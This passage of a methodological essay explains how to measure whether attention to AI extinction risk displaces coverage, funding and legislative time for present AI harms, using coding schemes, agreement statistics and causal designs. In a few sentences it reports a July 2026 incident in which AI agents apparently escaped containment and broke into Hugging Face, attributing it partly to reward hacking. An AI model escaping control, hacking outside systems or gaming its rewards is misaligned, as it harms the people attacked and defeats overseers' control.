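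The labelling rule can determine the result. If newspapers ran 60 articles about the break-in one month and changed nothing else, labelling them A would give a coefficient of 0, and labelling them both A and B would give +1. Labelling them only B would leave no coefficient to calculate, because A wouldn't rise. None of these results shows whether talk of extinction helped or hurt other coverage, so researchers should report the result with and without the break-in. A critic could also fairly say that 60 articles about hacking don't make up for lost coverage of biased algorithms, so if the original complaint was about bias, B should cover only articles about bias.

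An incident database may list one event several times, so counting its entries can overstate the number of harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor with at least five entries for the Hugging Face break-in, dated between 20 and 28 July. They include *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The AI Incident Database instead has a single entry, *Incident 1604*, with several news reports attached.

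### What "AI safety" covers

Searching for "AI safety" instead of reading the documents would go wrong because the term has more than one meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three ideas of the field, and each would affect a displacement test differently.

On the Safety Conception, which they favour, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. If A meant AI safety in this sense, it would include nearly all of B. A foundation that moved $1 million from auditing biased algorithms to preventing extinction would leave total AI safety funding unchanged, so the displacement would not show up as a rise in A.

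The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. This definition is much closer to existential risk, though a catastrophe can kill millions without being permanent. Some work is also hard to classify under it. For example, research on how models work internally might help detect either deception or discrimination, so a coder would need to know why the funder supported it.

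Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in engineered systems. Work on making models reliable with unusual inputs would count, even if its purpose was to prevent ordinary accidents. Theoretical work on why an advanced AI might seek power would not count, and neither would proposals to license large models. If category A were defined this way, it would leave out some of the work that critics most object to.

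Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge efforts to reduce harm on their merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between them. That may be a good way to run a research field, but finding out whether one part of the field is taking money from another requires drawing a line somewhere.

"Alignment" is no better as a search term. Bristow and colleagues complain that people use "misalignment" as a euphemism for biased decisions about jobs or credit scores. They also object to reserving "safety" for extinction risk, since someone wrongly arrested because of a biased system has reason to consider that a safety issue.

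### Ready-made schemes

The MIT AI Risk Repository is probably the best existing list of subjects. *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The subjects are divided into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and environmental harm.

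Neither taxonomy separates existential risk from present harms. "Before or after deployment" refers to the life of a particular system, so a biased parole algorithm already in use and a future superintelligence that escapes after its release would both count as post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues also say they could not record how severe or likely each risk is, so the researcher has to assign the 24 subdomains to A and B.

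That assignment can greatly affect the results. The subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, for example, includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. If a researcher assigns it all to A, a wave of ransomware looks like growing concern about extinction, while assigning it all to B makes a wave of warnings about engineered pandemics look like growing coverage of present harms. The subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals is the obvious place to count existential risk, but even it includes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Reward hacking was a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but the term also covers trivial cheating on coding tests.

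The subdomain numbers also differ between the published paper and the project's website. In the paper, cyberattacks and weapons are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. On the website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped. Anyone who merges two data sets by number could therefore count items about phone scams as items about biological weapons.

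*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a related MIT project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how extensively they cover each subdomain. These scores could show that bills still mention bias but cover it less extensively. The scores are ranks, though, so a drop from 3 to 2 may not be the same size as a drop from 2 to 1, and averaging the scores would not give a meaningful displacement coefficient.

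The MIT subdomains are most useful as a first set of labels, supplemented by the two questions about permanence and actual harm. Other researchers who disagree about where cyberattacks belong can then regroup the labels.

### Checking the labels

The rules should go into a codebook before anyone looks at the trend, with examples of hard cases and how to label each. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes a sensible procedure for policy documents. Researchers labelled individual passages, used several labels where needed and flagged uncertain cases for the team to discuss, while an editor checked samples. For a displacement test, shuffling the items and hiding their dates also helps, so that coders who expect a fall in B after May 2023 can't skew their labels to match.

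Two people should label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of items on which they agree is a misleading measure when a label is rare. If each coder gave the A label to a random 10 per cent of articles, they would still agree on 82 per cent of them, mostly by both leaving the label off. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

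A kappa of 1 means two coders agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance. If they agreed on 90 per cent of the articles, and chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is not good.

Global news studies such as those by Allaham and colleagues cover far more articles than people can read closely, so a language model has to do much of the labelling. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check a model's labels. The study examined which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge in public. A model labelled passages from company documents with the 24 MIT subdomains, and people then independently labelled a random sample of 500 passages.

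Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was between 0.43 and 0.72 for pairs of humans, and between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a human. For the specific risks, Saeri and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. It was 0.48 to 0.64 between humans and 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human. So the model agreed with a human coder at least as well as a second person would have. But the humans did not agree very well with one another, even though they were labelling corporate prose, which is probably easier to sort than an opinion column about human extinction.

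High agreement does not prevent bias if the remaining errors lean one way. Suppose coverage of existential risk (A) rises from 100 to 200 articles a month while coverage of present harms (B) stays at 100, and the model mislabels 10 per cent of A articles as B. Measured A then rises from 90 to 180 and measured B from 110 to 120, which gives a coefficient of 10/90, or about +0.11, when the true value is 0.

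More generally, if the model mislabels a fraction m of A articles as B and makes no errors in the other direction,

measured d = (true d + m) / (1 − m)

If m is 10 per cent, a true coefficient of −0.1 is estimated as exactly 0. A researcher who knows m can correct for it, but estimating m takes a decent sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check on 10 incidents, as groundwork for a larger study. A model with a 10 per cent error rate has about a one-in-three chance of making no errors in a random sample of 10. Estimating that error rate to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 A articles.

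The error rate may also change over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that its language model tended to overstate risk coverage in documents that contained governance language. If bills contain more such language each year, this error would make coverage of every risk appear to grow, and A and B would seem to help each other. News events can also change the error rate. Before July 2026, words such as "rogue" and "escaped" were a fair sign that an article about AI concerned loss of control. Afterwards, they also appeared in routine reports about computer security. Researchers should have people label a fresh sample after any event of that size and compare the model's error rates before and after it.

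### Counts, shares and ratios

Shares can mislead even when every item is labeled correctly. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident timeline, fraud and manipulation made up a growing proportion of AI incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to unreliable systems fell. Because shares add up to one, a rise in one forces at least one other to fall, even if the number of incidents in that category doesn't.

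This produces negative correlations without any displacement. Take k categories whose shares all vary by the same amount. Their sum is always 1, so its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of the k individual variances (σ² each) and the k(k − 1) covariances between pairs, which average ρσ², where ρ is the average correlation:

0 = kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²

Solving for ρ gives −1/(k − 1), so the correlation has to be −1 with two categories, and it averages −0.5 with three and about −0.04 with all 24 MIT subdomains. A researcher who divided AI coverage into existential risk, present harms and everything else could find a correlation of −0.5 between the first two and take it as evidence of distraction, even if editors had chosen every article independently.

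Real categories are rarely so evenly matched, and the problem almost disappears when A and B are both small parts of a large total. If articles on existential risk make up 1 per cent of everything a newspaper publishes and articles on present harms make up 2 per cent, random variation gives a correlation of only about −0.01. Shares of all articles are therefore much safer to use than shares of articles about AI risk.

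Dividing can also create false complementarity. In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson imagined someone assembling skeletons at random from a heap of bones. If you divide the lengths of each skeleton's thigh bone and shin bone by the length of its upper arm bone, the two ratios have a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5, even though the bones come from different people, because an unusually short arm bone makes both ratios large. In the same way, if a researcher divides A and B by the number of articles on some unrelated subject, a quiet month for that subject makes both appear to rise.

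In the 1980s the statistician John Aitchison developed methods for analysing shares by taking logarithms of the ratios between them. The ratio of B to another category does not change when a researcher adds or drops a third category, or when a news archive doubles in size and both categories double with it.

The ratio of articles about present harms (B) to articles about existential risk (A) is the wrong measure of displacement, because it can fall when B has lost nothing. If A rises from 20 to 90 while B stays at 80, log(B/A) falls from 1.39 to −0.12. It is better to compare B with a reference subject that talk of extinction is unlikely to affect, such as medical research that doesn't involve AI. If the reference subject also loses space to existential risk, the new ratio will understate displacement. Months with no articles on one of the subjects need merging with neighbouring months, because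 zero has no logarithm.

Counts are the right measure when the sample keeps the same newspapers, funders or committees and their records are complete, since the displacement coefficient uses counts. Shares suit claims about proportions, such as how a committee divided a three-hour hearing. Log-ratios are most useful when the archive is growing or its total size is unknown, but they measure proportional change, which must be converted to counts to calculate the coefficient. If log(B/reference) is 0.10 lower than it would otherwise have been, coverage of present harms is about 9.5 per cent lower. If 200 articles would otherwise have appeared, about 19 were lost, and dividing 19 by the number of extra articles about existential risk gives the size of the coefficient.

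## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Even with perfect counts, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which requires a comparison. The obvious comparison, between months with a lot of talk about extinction and months with little, can give an answer with the wrong sign.

### A common cause

Suppose general interest in AI, G, varies from month to month and raises both concerns, while existential risk (A) takes some coverage from present harms (B):

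A = G + u

B = G − 0.3A + v

Here u is whatever else affects A, such as a resignation, and v is whatever else affects B, such as a wrongful arrest. Each variable is measured as a deviation from its average. G, u and v are independent, and G and u each have a variance of 1. The true displacement coefficient is −0.3.

A simple regression of B on A estimates the slope Cov(A, B) / Var(A), which takes four steps to work out:

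1. Substituting for A gives B = G − 0.3(G + u) + v = 0.7G − 0.3u + v.
2. The variance of A is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The covariance of A and B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.
4. The slope is 0.4 / 2 = +0.2.

So the researcher would report that ten extra articles about extinction lead to two extra articles about present harms, when they actually displace three. The slope is off by 0.5, the share of A's variance that comes from general interest. If that share were a tenth, the slope would be −0.2, fairly close to the true value of −0.3. This is why most of the designs below use occasions when A changed for reasons unrelated to general interest.

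Adding general interest, G, to the regression would recover the true effect of −0.3 exactly, but nobody can observe G directly. A researcher might use searches for "ChatGPT" as a stand-in. If those searches equal G plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the estimate is about +0.03. If the noise variance is 0.25, the estimate is about −0.13, still less than half the size of the true effect.

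An analysis can also control for too much. If talk of extinction makes people curious about AI, and some of them go on to read about biased hiring tools, that is part of A's effect on B and evidence that the two concerns are complementary. Controlling for general interest in AI would remove this effect. Only interest that would have existed without the talk of extinction counts as a common cause.

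### Controlling for the total

Controlling for the total number of articles about AI risk, T, to account for general interest is worse than controlling for nothing. If every article is about either A or B, then B = T − A, so a regression of B on A and T gives a coefficient of exactly −1 on A, even if both counts came from a random number generator. The perfect fit is a warning sign, though someone might mistake it for strong evidence of distraction.

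*A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* (Arnold, Berrie and colleagues, 2020) shows that holding a total constant forces the same trade-off between its parts as using shares does. In its diet example, adding fat to what someone eats may affect body weight very differently from replacing other food with the same amount of fat. The displacement coefficient measures how coverage of present harms changes when coverage of extinction is added, but an analysis that holds total coverage constant assumes that the added coverage replaces other coverage.

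Using a third category as a comparison reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Controlling for things that neither concern can change, such as holidays, is a safer way to account for busy and quiet months.

Some totals are fixed, such as the hours in a day, an example Arnold and colleagues give. If a three-hour hearing covers only extinction and present harms, every minute spent on extinction is a minute not spent on present harms, and no regression is needed to show it. It would be more useful to know whether the committee would have held the hearing without the interest in extinction.

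### Before and after a sudden event

If an event raises A abruptly, a researcher can extend B's earlier trend past the event and compare it with what happened:

B(t) = a + b × t + c × After(t) + error

Here t is the date, b is the trend, After is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and c is the jump. Fitting the same equation to A gives A's jump, and the displacement coefficient is B's jump divided by A's.

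Suppose a well-known researcher resigns from an AI company with a warning about extinction. Daily coverage of present harms had been rising by one article a day and had reached 50 articles the day before. The trend implies 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 articles over the next five days, or 265 in all, but only 250 appear. Articles about existential risk, which had been steady, total 60 more than usual over the same five days. The coefficient is −15/60, or −0.25. A researcher who ignored the trend would have compared 250 with the 240 articles of the previous five days and reported +0.17.

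This calculation assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández) describes the main threats to these assumptions in studies of opinion surveys that an unexpected event interrupted. Other events may coincide with the one under study, or the event may set off reactions that have their own effects. The outcome may already have been changing before the event. Whoever controls the event's timing may have chosen the date for a reason connected with the outcome.

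The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 does badly on nearly all of these. It increased general interest in AI, which is the common cause the researcher is trying to avoid. In the model above, if half of the rise in A after an event comes from general interest, the event study gives +0.2, as the simple regression did. If 30 per cent of the rise comes from general interest, the estimate is 0 and the study doesn't detect the displacement. The release also gave researchers a new system to test for bias, which would have produced articles about present harms regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction. OpenAI chose the date and could brief people beforehand. The pause letter followed eight days later, so any window longer than about a week measures the combined effect of the release and the letter.

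An unexpected resignation can be a better event to study. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, no new product was attracting general interest, and few outsiders could have known the date. It is still far from a perfect experiment. His colleagues' support and, four days later, the executives' calls for a slower pace were separate events, so the usable window is four days at most. After that, a researcher can estimate the effect of the whole episode but not of the resignation alone. Opposition to data centres was also already growing, so B's trend is uncertain. People who resign in protest may also pick a week when reporters are paying attention. Muñoz and colleagues suggest studying several events of the same kind, since the peculiarities of each should partly average out.

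*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* examines how often this sort of comparison gives false alarms. It reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The standard methods gave false positives at more than twice the nominal rate of 5 per cent, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during the survey and opinions were drifting anyway.

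Anyone studying AI can run the same check on their own data. If 12 of 100 ordinary dates show a fall in present-harm coverage at least as big as the one after the resignation, the chance of a false alarm is closer to 12 per cent than to the figure in the regression output.

Before-and-after studies of the press can be very large. Fetzer and Garg (2025) used 135 million articles from 466 news sources to measure how media in other countries responded to natural disasters. These events have an advantage over most AI news because nobody chooses when they happen.

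### A less exposed group

A second group that the event hardly reached can show what would have happened to B anyway. This is difference-in-differences, and for displacement it takes the following form:

d = (change in B, exposed − change in B, less exposed) / (change in A, exposed − change in A, less exposed)

Imagine a news agency that runs a long series on extinction. Twenty newspapers subscribe to the agency and 20 similar ones don't. The average newspaper's monthly counts are:

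| Articles | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present harms, subscribers | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Present harms, others | 8 | 15 | +7 |
| Existential risk, subscribers | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| Existential risk, others | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The coefficient is (6 − 7) / (7 − 2), or −0.2, because the other newspapers increased their coverage of present harms by more than the subscribers did. Dividing 6 by 7, which uses only the subscribers' figures, would make the series appear to have greatly helped that coverage.

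The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the series both groups' coverage of present harms would have changed by the same amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) also lists two assumptions that are easier to overlook. The event must have no effect before it happens, and one group's exposure must not affect the other group.

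Both groups' coverage might have grown by the same percentage instead of the same number of articles. The other newspapers' coverage of present harms grew by 87.5 per cent. At that rate, subscribers would have reached 18.75 articles, not 17, and the coefficient would be about −0.55. The four "after" figures don't show which assumption is right. Several years of earlier data might, if the two groups' coverage had changed by similar numbers of articles but not by similar percentages, or the reverse.

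Effects on the other group are a particular danger when measuring displacement, because coverage that one newspaper drops may appear in another. If a subscriber has no room for a freelancer's story about a biased benefits system, the freelancer may sell it to a newspaper outside the agency. Subscribers then run one article fewer and the other newspapers run one more, so the comparison shows a loss of two articles, though readers as a whole have lost none.

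Researchers usually check for parallel trends by testing whether the groups moved together before the event. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have little power, so a study may pass only because it had too little data to reveal a problem. Publishing only the studies that pass distorts the results further. One alternative they describe is to assume that the groups drifted apart after the event by no more than they ever had before it. If the gap between subscribers and others had never moved by more than half an article, the effect on present harms would be between −1.5 and −0.5 articles, and d between −0.3 and −0.1. These ranges leave out sampling error, which is much larger in this example.

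Placebo tests can also expose a bad comparison. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* sorts them by whether the researcher changes the outcome, the treatment or the population, and the checklist in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) includes the same three types. For the news agency, one could look for an "effect" on football coverage, pretend that the series ran a year earlier, or repeat the analysis on supplements that print no agency copy. Coverage of AI companies' profits would be a more revealing outcome than football coverage, because it responds to general interest in AI and football coverage hardly does. If profits coverage also changed more at subscribers, general interest in AI probably did too. But this test assumes that the series on extinction didn't crowd out business stories.

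The traditional regression can also be biased when groups become exposed at different times, for example when newspapers hire their first AI-risk reporter in different years. It sometimes uses newspapers that hired early as the comparison for those that hired late. If the effect on the early ones is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth as if it were an ordinary trend. In theory, the estimate can then be negative even if every true effect is positive.

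In practice this seems to be less of a problem than econometricians feared. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-run 1,430 difference-in-differences analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0 per cent of comparisons for one method and 14.9 per cent for another. Many of those changes were noise, and the sign changed with a significant difference between the two estimates in only 2.8 and 3.9 per cent of comparisons. Since the argument about AI is mainly about whether the effect is positive or negative, it is still worth running both the older and newer methods. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, offer a current guide to the choices.

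Researchers can compare more and less exposed places to study money as well as news. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes* compares charitable tax deductions within pairs of American counties that had different amounts of political advertising.

### A weighted mix of other countries

Sometimes only one country or institution is exposed, and no single other one resembles it. The synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted average of several:

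estimated B without the event = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The researcher chooses them so that the mix resembles the exposed country before the event. The estimated effect is the gap between the country and the mix after the event.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 would be a natural subject. Suppose that, for five years before the summit, British coverage of present harms closely matched a weighted average of coverage in Canada (50 per cent), Australia (30 per cent) and Ireland (20 per cent). After the summit, those countries publish 14, 12 and 10 articles on present harms per 10,000, which gives a weighted average of 12.6. Britain publishes 11.9, a shortfall of 0.7. If British coverage of existential risk is 3.5 articles per 10,000 above the same weighted average, the coefficient is −0.7 divided by 3.5, or −0.2.

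Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out when to trust such a result. No mix of other countries can match one that is more extreme than all of them, as Britain may be if its newspapers wrote more about AI than any other country's. The event must also not affect the comparison countries. Canadian and Australian newspapers covered the summit too, and if that displaced some of their coverage of present harms, the British shortfall would look too small. Finally, the British government announced the summit months ahead, so Abadie's advice would be to move the start date in the analysis back to before anyone could have reacted. This does not in itself bias the estimate, because the method allows the effect to differ from month to month.

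Moving the date back is also a good test. In a study of German reunification, Abadie and two co-authors pretended that it had happened in 1980 instead of 1990. The synthetic West Germany still followed the real one through the 1980s, and the gap between them opened around 1990. Another test is to drop each comparison country in turn and see whether the result holds. A researcher can also pretend that each of the other countries held the summit and check whether Britain's gap is unusually large. With 20 comparison countries, Britain has a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest gap by luck, so this test can only just reach the usual 5 per cent significance level.

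A close match before the event is necessary but not very reassuring. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) used simulations based on data about Alaska's yearly payments to residents to show that results depended on choices most researchers treat as trivial, and that the closeness of the match before the event didn't show which choice was right. For instance, the standard software has different defaults in the statistics programs R and Stata. Results can also depend on which category a researcher leaves out. In one small example, the importance of an unrelated variable was about 25, 28 or 46 per cent, depending only on which of three categories was missing. A researcher who uses R and finds that the summit displaced coverage should therefore check that Stata gives the same result.

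### An instrument

An instrument is something that moves A and touches B only through A. It lets researchers use the part of A's variation that has nothing to do with general interest. With Z for the instrument,

d = Cov(Z, B) / Cov(Z, A)

In the common-cause model, Z would be one component of u. Z is unrelated to G and v, so Cov(Z, B) is −0.3 × Cov(Z, A), and the ratio gives the correct value, −0.3.

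Good instruments are hard to find. One possibility is the lottery Canada's House of Commons has used since 2004 to decide which members can propose bills or motions. Before each draw, a researcher could list the members who have spoken about extinction from AI. The instrument would be the number of them who drew early places, minus the number expected by chance. Suppose each additional listed member with an early place adds three hours of debate on existential risk and removes 0.6 hours of debate on present harms. The coefficient is then −0.6/3, or −0.2, meaning that each added hour on existential risk reduces debate on present harms by 0.2 hours.

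The lottery makes the draw random, but the draw may still affect present harms other than through existential risk. A member who worries about extinction may well put a clause about deepfakes in the same bill. If Z affects B directly by c and affects A by p, the estimate is d + c/p. If the members in this example had spent 0.6 hours on deepfakes for every three on extinction, a true coefficient of −0.2 would be estimated as 0. A weaker instrument has a smaller p, so the same direct effect distorts the estimate more.

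This seems to happen in published work. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 articles from three leading journals and found that researchers often overestimated the strength of their instruments and understated the uncertainty. In most of the studies, the instrument gave a much larger estimate than an ordinary regression did. In the observational studies, the difference was greatest where the instrument was weakest, as one would expect if many of the instruments had direct effects, but the studies with randomised instruments did not show that pattern. The Canadian lottery is random but would probably be a weak instrument, because few members have ever proposed anything about extinction.

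The best-known instrument for news coverage would be hard to use here. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* used the Olympics and other unrelated news that pushes disasters out of the bulletins, but the Olympics would push out articles about biased algorithms as well as articles about extinction.

### Earlier values of each series

A researcher with long weekly series of A and B may use each week's values to predict the next week's:

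B(t) = a + b × B(t − 1) + c × A(t − 1) + error

If c isn't zero, last week's coverage of existential risk helps predict this week's coverage of present harms, even after accounting for last week's coverage of present harms. Economists call this Granger causality, a name that causes a good deal of confusion. Longer versions include several earlier weeks. The data are easy to get, and a researcher doesn't have to wait for an event.

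A common cause may affect one concern sooner than the other. A columnist can warn about extinction on the day a new model comes out, while an auditor needs a week or more to test the model for bias. Suppose that A(t) = G(t) + u(t) and B(t) = G(t − 1) + v(t), where general interest G in one week is unrelated to G in the next, and G, u and v each have variance 1. Last week's A and this week's B both include last week's general interest, so c comes out at +0.5 even though neither concern affects the other. Including last week's B doesn't help, because it reflects general interest from the week before that.

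Displacement can also happen too fast for this design to detect. If an editor drops a story about surveillance to make room for one about extinction, both decisions fall in the same week and become part of the equation's error term.

Researchers can often detect a failed model by checking whether later coverage appears to affect earlier coverage. If next week's talk of extinction appears to affect this week's coverage of present harms, either something else is influencing both or editors expected that talk. Passing this test proves little, since the example with the columnist and the auditor would pass it. These models are best for forecasting and for describing how long a burst of coverage lasts.

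### Randomised exposure

The surest way to break the link with general interest is to choose at random who hears about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run survey experiments of this kind. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' averages. To get a displacement coefficient, the researcher divides that by the difference in A.

Suppose 2,000 people read either an article about extinction or an article about gardening, and then each receive £10. They can keep the money or give any of it to various charities. Charities working on existential risk get £1.50 on average from people who read about extinction and £1.00 from people who read about gardening. Charities working on present harms get £2.10 from the extinction group and £2.20 from the gardening group. The coefficient is −0.10/0.50, or −0.2.

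If the second group read about biased algorithms instead of gardening, the difference between the groups would mix the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading about bias. If people had to divide the whole £10 between the two causes, the coefficient would be −1 by construction, as it was when the researcher controlled for the total. Asking people to rank the risks would create the same problem.

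Randomisation assumes that the groups stay comparable, so the first thing to check is whether more people dropped out of one than the other. It also assumes that participants don't guess the purpose and try to please the researcher. The bigger limitation is that the experiment shows only how one article affects people who have just read it, not how an editor fills a page or how a foundation divides its budget.

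Randomised experiments on institutions are possible but harder to arrange. A campaign group that plans to brief 100 legislators' offices about extinction could pick them at random from a list of 200, and a researcher could compare how many questions the briefed and unbriefed offices asked about deepfakes and biased decisions. Offices talk to one another, so it would be wise to randomise by party or region.

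### When a study finds nothing

A study that finds no significant displacement may have had little chance of detecting any. The smallest detectable effect is, by convention, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size has an 80 per cent chance of finding at the 5 per cent significance level.

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains where the usual figure comes from. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of estimates to clear that line, the true effect has to lie about another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes about 2.8 in total. For a comparison of two groups, World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives

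smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome after allowing for anything the study controls for, and N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the groups.

In the news agency example, if the change in a newspaper's monthly articles about present harms has a standard deviation of 5, then with 20 newspapers in each group the standard error is 5 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 1.58 articles, and the smallest detectable effect is 4.4 articles. The series added five articles about existential risk, so the smallest detectable displacement coefficient is about 0.89. The study could probably detect displacement only if it were almost complete.

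The study's estimate of −0.2 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.82 to +0.42, and the interval would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the rise of five articles. It would be correct to report "no evidence of distraction", but the result is also consistent with serious distraction. In a study this small, an estimate must be at least 0.62 in size to be statistically significant. If the true effect is −0.2, any significant estimate will therefore be at least three times the size of the true effect.

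Detecting a coefficient of −0.2 would take about 390 newspapers in each group. Finding a bigger event would help more, because doubling the rise in A helps as much as quadrupling the number of newspapers. If the series had added 20 articles about existential risk to each subscriber's coverage instead of five, the original 40 newspapers could have detected a coefficient of about 0.22.

An estimate below the smallest detectable effect can still be statistically significant, because it needs to exceed only 1.96 standard errors, while the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. MDRC therefore recommends reporting both the smallest detectable effect and the estimate with its standard error or confidence interval. For studies that use an instrument or difference-in-differences, Evidence for Action's *Guidance for Sample Size, Statistical Power, and Smallest Detectable Effect Size Calculations*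 recommends reporting how strongly the instrument is associated with the treatment, and suggests calculations for 90 per cent power as well as 80.

To conclude that displacement is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, m, inside which an effect would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out everything outside it. Both of these must hold:

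(estimate + m) / standard error > 1.645

(m − estimate) / standard error > 1.645

Suppose a larger study has 400 newspapers in each group and estimates d at −0.02, with a standard error of about 0.07. With a margin of 0.15, the two results are about 1.84 and 2.40, so the researcher can conclude that the coefficient lies between −0.15 and +0.15. With a margin of 0.1, the test fails because the first result is only about 1.13. Passing the test is equivalent to having the 90 per cent confidence interval, here about −0.14 to +0.10, fit inside the margin. An ordinary significance test would have given a result of "not significant" in either case.

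Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can always choose one that the interval fits. Swoboda and colleagues conceded "some" distraction without setting such a margin. If a critic and a defender agreed beforehand that any effect weaker than −0.1 was unimportant, they could test whether the effect was that weak. But if the true coefficient were exactly 0, a study like this one would need about 1,700 newspapers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect of −0.1 or stronger.

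Effects on funding are even harder to detect because there are so few large funders. With ten foundations in each group and a standard deviation of $2 million, the smallest detectable change in funding is about $2.5 million per foundation. If funding for existential risk had risen by $3 million more in one group than in the other, the smallest detectable coefficient would be about 0.83.

### How long to wait

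Public attention shifts within days of an event, and newspaper coverage follows almost as fast. A foundation may take a year to change its programme and several more to finish paying grants it has already promised. Laws can take longer to change. A study of grants in the month after a resignation would therefore estimate an effect near zero, even if the resignation eventually shifted half the budget.

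The sign of the coefficient can also change over time. Suppose a warning produces 100 extra articles about existential risk in one month and none afterwards. In that month it displaces 30 articles about present harms, a coefficient of −0.3. But the excitement leads two newspapers to hire AI reporters, who together write five extra articles a month about present harms for the next year. Those 60 articles bring the net effect over the 13 months to 30 more articles about present harms, a coefficient of +0.3. Both figures are correct for their periods, so studies should report the cumulative effect at several dates.

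The longer researchers wait to measure an effect, the more other events might explain the result. Abadie suggests using leading indicators when an effect is slow to appear. These might be calls for proposals or job advertisements for programme staff in the case of grants, and committee agendas and draft bills in the case of laws. Leading indicators help only if they predict the final outcome. Many bills never pass, so a fall in draft bills about biased algorithms might have no effect on the law.

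These delays, and the small number of funders and legislatures, mean that the best design differs between resources:

| Design | Public attention | Press coverage | Philanthropic money | Legislators' and regulators' time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after an event | Good for daily searches | Good for the first few days | Poor, because decisions are slow | Fair for weekly questions, poor for laws |
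| Less exposed group | Regions that saw less of the story | Newspapers outside a news agency | Donors whom a campaign didn't reach | States or committees with less exposure |
| Synthetic control | Countries | Countries | Rarely possible | The host of a summit against other countries |
| Instrument | Hard to find | Hard to find | Hard to find | Lotteries for proposing bills, but weak |
| Earlier values | Forecasting only | Forecasting only | Too few years | Usually too few sessions |
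| Randomised exposure | Survey experiments | Story pitches to random editors | Appeals to random donors | Briefings to random offices |

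## Testing for displacement in public attention

Researchers have measured public attention to AI's risks in two ways. They survey people about how likely, serious or worrying a risk is, and they use search statistics and follower counts to see what people look at unprompted. The two measures can differ because someone can stay worried about deepfakes for years without reading about them.

The psychologist Elke Weber suggested in 2006 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that as they worry more about one hazard they worry less about others. The covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this on climate change. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. Sisco and colleagues (2023) examined worry and attention separately. They found that the pandemic drew attention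 away from climate change, which supports a finite pool of attention, but they did not find support for a finite pool of worry.

If attention to AI risks works the same way, talk of extinction could make people less likely to read about biased algorithms, even if they stay just as worried about them. Most of the evidence on AI comes from surveys that ask people to rate risks, and displacement is least likely to show up in those ratings.

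### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

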